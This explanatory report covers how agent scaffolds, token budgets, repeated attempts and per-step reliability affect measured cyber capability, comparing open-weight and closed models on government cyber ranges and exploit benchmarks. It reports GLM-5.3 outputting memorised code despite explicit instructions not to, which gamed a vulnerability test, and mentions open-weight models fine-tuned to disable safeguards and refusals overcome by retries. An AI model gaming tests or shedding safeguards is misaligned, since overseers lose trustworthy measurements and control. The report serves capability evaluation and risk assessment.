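# How agent reliability and scaffolding affect the cyber capability of AI models

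## What is an agent scaffold, and how is cyber capability tested?

The cyber capability of an AI model is its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Governments and AI companies have measured it for several years because defenders can use it to fix weaknesses before they are exploited, and attackers can use it to break in. At first, they could measure it by chatting with the model. But a language model takes in text and returns text, and on its own it cannot open a file, run a command or see that the command failed. To break into a system, it needs software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This software is called a scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make up an agent.

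A test of an agent therefore always measures a model and its scaffold together. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the agent as ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the machinery around it, and argue that performance is a property of the pair. H stands for "harness", which many engineers use interchangeably with "scaffold". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines them separately, with the harness as the code that keeps the agent running and the scaffold as the extra layer of tools and memory. For measurement, the broad sense of "scaffold", which covers both, is more useful because an evaluator who swaps one agent program for another usually changes both at once.

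### The loop

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, wrote down formally what such an agent does. It works in numbered steps, and each step t has three parts:

- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). The model reads the agent's memory m and writes a response r, which contains an action a, such as a command that displays a file.
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The scaffold runs the action on the environment, which moves from its old state s to a new one and returns an observation o (the contents of the file, say, or an error message).
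- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The scaffold adds the response and the observation to memory, and the next step begins.

Only the first line involves the model. The other two are ordinary code, and the choices in that code matter a good deal. In the agent that Zhang and colleagues built, memory holds only the original prompt and the last three rounds, so at step 10 the model sees the prompt and what happened at steps 7, 8 and 9. A password it found at step 2 is no longer in memory unless the model has kept copying it forward or saved it to a file. The response format has a "log" field that helps with this. Another builder could keep the full history, or ask the model to summarise it from time to time, and the result would be a different agent using the same model.

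### What a builder can change

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Every agent that lets the model act by itself gives it some way to read, search, edit and run code, but the number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 (the human user does all the navigating) to 37. Rombaut also counted seven strategies for shortening an agent's history when it grows too long.

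Builders also choose a planning format. The Cybench agent must write a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log entry before each action, whereas a sparser version writes only the action. Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds and found that the best one depended on the model. Builders must also decide how many agents to use. A single agent can do the whole job, or a supervisor can assign parts of it to specialists, as in T-Agent, which *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes. The specialists can run on different models.

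The budget limits how long an attempt can last. Evaluators set it in different units and at very different sizes. An unguided Cybench task allows 15 steps, for example, while the longest test described below allows 100 million tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that a failure under a tight budget may only mean that the model used up its budget. They want evaluators to report a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score.

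The last choice is the stopping rule, which determines when a run is over. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys these rules in 17 common agent frameworks. OpenAI's framework treats a text answer as final if it has the expected form and the model has called no tool. Hugging Face's smolagents instead has a dedicated "final answer" tool. A model that writes a progress note without calling a tool may therefore end its run under the first rule but continue under the second. Most frameworks also set hard limits, without which an agent can loop indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual ones, including maximum turns, timeouts and retry limits.

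### Four kinds of test, from short to long

The shortest tests are static ones, in which a model answers questions and a program marks the answers. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, including CyberMetric, with about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and SecEval, with more than 2,000. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) includes a set of cybersecurity questions that are closely related to dangerous knowledge but don't reveal it. Such tests are cheap to run and show whether a model has learned the field's facts. They are a weak guide to how well it can carry out attacks, because they involve almost no scaffold and nothing in them reacts to what the model does. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 88% of 1,996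 single-choice questions about hacking competitions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares that figure with the 19.5% of actual competition tasks that the model solved.

Those competition tasks are called capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. The solver has to recover a secret string, the flag, hidden inside a deliberately vulnerable program. Cybench collects 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The agent gets a task description, some starter files and a command line on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise.

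What made Cybench popular, I suspect, is its measure of difficulty.

For each task, the benchmark records the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Unlike most difficulty ratings, they are measured from real performance, but they are hard to compare across competitions because each drew a different field of entrants. Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into optional subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag. An evaluator can leave out the subtasks (the "unguided" score), use them as guidance but count only the final flag, or give partial credit for each one the agent answers.

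CTFs show that an agent can act, and their scoring leaves little room for dispute. However, each puzzle mostly exercises one skill in a small, closed setting. Fixed collections also become less useful as tests over time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites a rise in solve rates on such puzzles from 6% to over 75% within twenty months.

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures partial progress on 41 tasks involving known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark tests whether it can build an exploit, not whether it can find the flaw. Progress is measured by 16 capability flags, which here are checkpoints rather than hidden strings, in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are coverage, bug triggering,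 target-specific primitives, general-purpose primitives, and control-flow hijack and code execution. A primitive is a reusable building block of an exploit. A program verifies every flag without using a language model as a judge, and the agent keeps each flag it earns for the rest of the run.

Each run lasts up to 300 turns, a turn being one round of model thinking plus one tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a spending cap would disadvantage models with expensive providers and a time cap would disadvantage models on slow servers. In ExploitGym, another benchmark, a two-hour limit gave some models about eight times as many turns as others. A turn limit isn't perfectly even either, since by Lee and Brumley's count some models write about three times as much per turn as others. They also ran the tests in up to three arrangements: a plain, uniform scaffold; the same scaffold with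 coaching messages along the way; and, for one model only, the vendor's own agent program. Comparing these arrangements partly separates the scaffold's effect from the model's.

The longest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the agent must complete a whole chain of attack steps. The best known is "The Last Ones", from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute built it because even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 hosts across four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold in the network, may use up to 100 million tokens, and is scored on the number of steps it completes.

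A range is the closest of these tests to a real intrusion, but nobody defends the network and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Results from one range are also statistically weaker than those from a CTF suite, because a range is in effect one task and a suite has dozens. Stalled runs are hard to interpret too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that an agent may stop at step 11 because it lacks the hacking skill for step 12 or because it can no longer sustain a plan over such a long task, and that the record of completed steps does not show which.

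### One attempt or several

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, so its score also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the true success rate is 30%, the same agent on the same network has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed.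 For k = 5, it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

The formula applies to each task separately. An agent that always solves the same 30% of a suite's tasks and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@5 is still 30%.

The figure that matters depends on whether an attacker can start again from a clean copy. Someone who works on a downloaded program can fail four times in private and keep the fifth result, so pass@5 fairly describes the threat. On a live network, the effects of earlier attempts remain, and a failed attempt may alert the owner. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between stateful and non-stateful environments central to its account of what an adversary can do.

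Benchmarks differ in how they score repeated runs, so comparing their headline numbers is risky. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt in their main comparison and took the best of three when they compared scaffolds. AISI averages the number of steps completed over repeated runs, usually ten. Lee and Brumley pool the flags from three runs, so an agent can get credit for a combination of flags that it never found in any single run.

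### What open weights add

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders exchange text with it through an interface. This access is enough to build a scaffold, so anyone with an account can give the model new tools, a better memory or helper agents, as far as the developer's rules and filters allow.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them can change the model as well as the scaffold. The main method is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, which can add skills or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some developers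 who keep their models' parameters private also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines and can monitor what customers do with it.

Someone with their own copy of a model can also easily switch off any filters that sit outside it, and the developer can't monitor their use, ban them or take the release back. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o when outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively flattering, but that it can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

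The price of an attempt also matters to anyone who plans to make many. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Among open-weight models, the same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

Not everyone who can download a model can use these freedoms, because the largest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore attributes the risk of misuse of frontier models mainly to well-resourced actors.

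## Do models with similar benchmark scores differ on multi-step attacks?

Models with similar benchmark scores can differ on multi-step attacks, and the clearest published case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It tested them on a set of short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each open-weight model matched a closed model four or five months older on the short tasks, but both lagged further behind the closed models on The Last Ones.

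The short set has 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are suited to someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the eight hardest require a specialist with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2's average success rate was about the same as that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both overall and at each of the four levels. V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5.

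AISI averaged ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on its range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 had matched an Anthropic model on the short tasks, but here it got only as far as that model's predecessor, Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models for hacking. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

The contrast is between short agentic tasks and a long one. The short tasks also need an agent, since they include exploiting flaws and taking programs apart, and their limit of 2.5 million tokens is far more than a model needs to answer a question. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full suite of 96 short tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. The difference on the long attack therefore probably comes from its length, or from a particular step in it, rather than from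 how the models use a large budget.

For GLM-5.2 the difference is modest. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first third of the attack. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at step 11, though we can't tell why from the step count. V4-Pro's drop is larger, from a tie with Opus 4.5 on benchmarks to a loss against an older and weaker model on the attack.

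AISI treats its few ranges as weaker evidence than its short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Refusals hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts were enough to overcome the refusal.

### Kimi K3 and exploit development

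In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models.

One of K3's ten runs completed all 32 steps. If the average was 17, the other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, so the mean is not an especially good description of any run. Four closed models had already finished the range by then, and the best two finished it in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

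The two institutes also ran ExploitBench, in which an agent starts from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and builds the strongest exploit it can. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 never reached the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

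These results complicate the findings from the short tasks. If open-weight models fell behind mainly because attacks are long, K3 should have done relatively better on ExploitBench, where it works on one flaw in one program, than on the range, a network of 20 machines. But it earned about 42% of the leaders' score on ExploitBench and completed about 60% of their steps on the range. The two scales are not really comparable, and an ExploitBench run can last 300 turns. Still, a model this far behind at building exploits is short of hacking skill, whatever its other weaknesses.

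The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the gap reflects maximum ability rather than what an ordinary customer would get. Small gaps deserve little weight, because GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which CAISI finished about two weeks earlier.

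Later open-weight models are not always better at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the offensive ability of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3.

Closed models show the same sort of mismatch between tests. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran several models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the puzzles and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Opus 4.8 was 22 points behind GPT-5.5 on the puzzles but within three points of it on ExploitBench.

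### Knowledge and attack performance

The mismatch is much larger when one of the tests is static, such as a set of multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions and practical tasks. Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, scored 88% on the CyberMetric questions and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87%. The two were also one point apart on SecEval, another set of questions. But on a subset of Cybench's puzzles, using the same simple agent, GPT-5 solved 28% and Qwen3-32B solved 10%.

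The gap was smaller on an easier set of 23 puzzles, where the two models scored 58% and 45%. So the gap widens as the tasks get harder, from none on the questions to almost threefold on Cybench.

All six authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes a security agent called CAI and two of the models compared, alias0 and alias1. The finding that knowledge tests are not enough suits a company that sells agents, but the company has no obvious way to gain from the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, since it makes neither.

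In a further example, the company's own models, alias1 and alias0, tied on short agentic tasks but differed on longer ones. Both solved 67% of the easy puzzles, but alias1 solved 31% of Cybench and alias0 14%, and they scored 50% and 30% on a set of small cyber ranges. The ranking can also flip between benchmarks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 on Cybench by 46% to 28% but lost to it on the ranges by 50% to 60%, a difference of about one range out of ten.

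### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

The other widely cited case is the US evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which CAISI ran in April 2026. V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's own suite, which covers hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

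CAISI's scores for V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 on five of the tests are below. The owners of an unpublished test keep its tasks private, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on them.

| Test | Task | Unpublished? | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer science questions | No | 90% | 91% | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix software bugs, as an agent | No | 74% | 79% | 5 |
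| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Solve abstract puzzles | Yes | 46% | 63% | 17 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language, as an agent | Yes | 44% | 60% | 16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles, as an agent | No | 32% | 46% | 14 |

V4-Pro even beat Opus 4.6 slightly on all three mathematics tests. Its apparent parity with the frontier disappears in the last three rows.

Only one of those rows, CTF-Archive-Diamond, tests hacking, and it is the weakest evidence in the table. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of its puzzles and estimated the full score statistically. The puzzles also come from a teaching platform at Arizona State University, so they are not held out. PortBench is the only test in the table that is both agentic and unpublished, but it doesn't involve hacking.

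V4-Pro might also have scored higher with a better agent or a bigger budget. CAISI used a plain, general-purpose agent that comes with Inspect, an evaluation software package. For PortBench and the hacking puzzles, it set a budget of one million weighted tokens, which counts everything the model writes in full but only a small fraction of most of what it reads. CAISI partly acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and budget. Set-up matters even without an agent. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied lowered the scores by 5 to 10%.

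CAISI can answer some of these objections. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4-Pro look bad. Within each test, it gave every model the same agent and budget, and it used DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check for mistakes in running V4-Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

The advance commitment is a good answer to the charge of picking benchmarks, but not to the complaint about the agent. The GPQA check doesn't address that complaint either, because GPQA is a question-and-answer test and would give the same result with a bad agent as with a good one. The equal treatment helps more, since a plain agent and a tight budget presumably held back Opus 4.6 as well. The result would reverse only if they had held back V4-Pro much more. That is possible, because the best scaffold for a Cybench task already depended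 on the model in 2024, but CAISI did not test for it here.

### Contamination, choice of benchmarks or weaker agency?

Suppose the gap is real. It could still have several causes, and they predict different things.

Contamination means that a test's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. A contaminated model should do worse on tests that weren't in that data, whether or not they need an agent. Selective reporting means that the developer published the tests on which its model does well, perhaps after tuning the model for them. That model should do worse on tests that someone else picks. A model with weaker agency should do worse on tasks that need many actions in a row, even if the tasks are familiar.

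The table above allows a rough check because its published and unpublished groups both include tests with and without an agent. Without an agent, V4-Pro is 1 point behind Opus 4.6 on published questions and 17 behind on unpublished puzzles. With an agent, it is 5 points behind on published bugs and 16 behind on unpublished programs. The gap is much larger on unpublished tests but hardly changes when a test needs an agent.

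Percentages near 100% can hide large differences in ability, so comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is a useful check. Opus 4.6's odds are about 1.1 times V4-Pro's on GPQA-Diamond and 1.3 times on SWE-Bench Verified, but about twice V4-Pro's on both ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, so the pattern is the same as with percentages.

This check is crude because it has only one test of each type and every row covers a different subject. Contamination also doesn't easily explain why V4-Pro is 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, since those puzzles are public. Selective reporting explains that gap better, because DeepSeek's own report omits CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Under either explanation, CAISI's evaluation is poor evidence that V4-Pro is a weak agent. The evidence for that weakness comes from AISI's cyber range.

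CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Opus 4.6, but at only 41.7% on PortBench, about 18 points below Opus 4.6. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Evaluators found that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai (August 2026), relied on memory when tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. A model that remembers the original code has an unfair advantage because it can detect the changes. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. Sometimes this code provided an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had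 already made.

Cutting off internet access would not have prevented this, since the code was in the model's parameters. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code despite explicit instructions not to, and reached correct answers that way. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation could inflate scores on both sides of the comparison. The 80% figure covers only successful runs and does not show how many of them would have failed without the memorised code.

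GLM-5.3's ranking also depends on the choice of benchmark. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives figures from the developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). On CyberGym, a large collection of real vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But it did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

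Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Without Mythos 5's score on the same scenarios, we can't tell which of the two is the better agent.

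To isolate the effect of weaker agency, an evaluator would need short and long tasks that require the same hacking skills and are equally unfamiliar to the model. None of these studies includes such a pair. AISI's comparison comes closest, but the later steps of The Last Ones may require skills that the short tasks seldom test.

### Why Cybench no longer separates the leading models

Many comparisons of hacking ability still quote Cybench, but its scores now mean little for the strongest models. Mythos Preview essentially saturates the benchmark, according to notes on the AI research summary site jc-aiwiki about a June 2026 article by the research group Epoch AI. CAISI now lists Cybench as a "historical benchmark" and uses its old results only to show trends over time. Less than a year earlier, Sonnet 4.5 scored 46% and Qwen3-32B scored 10%, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

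The statistical model that CAISI uses to combine its benchmarks makes it easy to see what goes wrong. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two models' abilities differ by 2, the stronger one has about seven times the odds of solving any given task. On 40 easy tasks, with difficulties 4 below the weaker model's ability and 6 below the stronger one's, the weaker model solves each task with a probability of 98.2% and the stronger one with 99.8%. Their average scores are 39.3 and 39.9, a difference of less than one task, which a single unlucky run would hide. On 40 tasks with difficulty halfway between their abilities, the probabilities are 27% and 73%, and the expected scores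 are about 11 and 29.

Two models that both score close to 100% on Cybench may have nearly equal or very different abilities, and their scores can't show which. The benchmark remains useful for small or older models, because its tasks are still close to the limit of what they can do.

Ranges also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, but by July at least five had, including K3. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Success rates on AISI's hardest range therefore show a very sharp difference between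 generations, but they already can't be used to distinguish the two newer models from each other.

### How many months behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators often convert scores into time by asking how much earlier a closed model reached the same level. The two government institutes have done this, and Epoch AI has done it for both AI in general and hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's hacking estimate. Lyptus Research made another estimate in a study of 291 tasks, reported by The Decoder. The figures for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests come from the release dates of the models that CAISI found similar.

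| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All domains | 6 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro | All domains | 8 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| The Decoder | Several | Hacking | 5.7 |
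| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | All domains | 4 |

AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag excludes V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, which would put the lag at more than 7 months. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its estimates the lag has shortened.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the eight-month figure is for V4-Pro, a weaker model than GLM-5.2, and covers mathematics and science as well as hacking. It is therefore a poor guide to how far the best open-weight hacking model lags.

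The choice of tests explains more of the difference. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. CAISI found GLM-5.2 especially weak at this, scoring 21.4% on ExploitBench against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's short tasks, which also cover cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. An index made up mostly of exploit tests will probably show a longer lag.

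The two organisations even disagree about whether hacking is a weak point for open-weight models. Epoch's figures show these models lagging by more months in hacking than in general capability, whereas CAISI's show GLM-5.2 lagging by fewer. Tuning to public benchmarks may be part of the reason. Epoch warns that open-weight developers seem to do this more aggressively, so its general index could understate the gap. CAISI's suite includes tests that developers can't easily tune for.

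The token budget can matter more than any of this. Lyptus measured ability as a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can handle. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table. Giving one side of a comparison the larger budget could therefore eliminate the measured gap or double it.

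All these estimates also reduce each model to a single level of ability. In CAISI's formula, a model with higher ability (θ) has a better chance on every task, short or long, so the formula cannot represent two models that tie on short tasks and differ on long ones. The fitting procedure gives each of them an average ability, which hides their difference on long tasks.

Months are also a poor measure of lag when the frontier moves in jumps. In CAISI's April evaluation, V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier, but GPT-5.5 had more than ten times its odds of solving a given task. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model, about seven months ahead of the trend in its cyber index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months according to jc-aiwiki. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models from before that jump, and cautions that the result does not predict whether open-weight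 models will make a similar one.

GLM-5.3 is the first real test of that. Its developer, Z.ai, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's and close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which came out only four months earlier. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to such models. By Barry's figures, however, GLM-5.3 is at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

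## Why do small differences in reliability grow over many steps?

Each step of a long attack usually depends on the steps before it, so one failure can end the attempt. In the simplest model, an agent completes every step with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier, and can't repair a failed step. It then completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete all of them 19% of the time. That rises to 52% for an agent with a 98% chance at each step, and 72% for one with a 99% chance. It would take hundreds of trials of a single step to tell these agents apart, but the best would complete the whole attack almost four times as often as the worst.

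Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate s. Solving pⁿ = s gives

n = ln s / ln p.

An agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, 34 steps at 98% and 69 at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, because ln p is close to −(1 − p) when p, the success rate per step, is close to 1. A move from 98% to 99% looks trivial on a short test. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

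### Retries and repeated runs

The simple model treats every error as fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices each failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both tries fail, so an agent with a 95% chance per try completes each step with probability 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and all 32 steps with probability 92%. If the agent notices only half of its failures, its chance of completing all 32 steps falls to 43%.

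An attacker can also repeat the whole run. If each run has a 19% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%.

| Success per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 32 steps, one retry per step | At least one success in ten 32-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 92% | 88% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% | 99% | Over 99% |
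| 99% | 92% | 72% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also warns, based on measured runs, that reliability can seem adequate at 8 steps but be approaching zero by 32.

Repeated runs shrink the gap between agents. The 98% agent is almost three times as likely as the 95% agent to succeed in a single run, but after ten runs both will probably have succeeded at least once. An attacker who can start again from a clean copy therefore cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Against a stateful target, the first attempt matters most, so the gap remains.

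Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents complete jobs by sending requests to web services. They ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. The models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as solved if any of the five runs succeeded, but between 42% and 86% when all five had to succeed. The models differed mostly in how consistently they solved tasks, which an evaluator who reported only the best of five runs would have missed.

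### Do agents have a half-life?

To test the compounding model on real agents, researchers need tasks of many lengths. The research organisation METR assembled 170 of them, in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long humans took. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fits METR's results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. An agent then has a half-life, T₅₀, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate on a task of length t is

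S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

This has the same form as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. The agent reaches 80% only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long.

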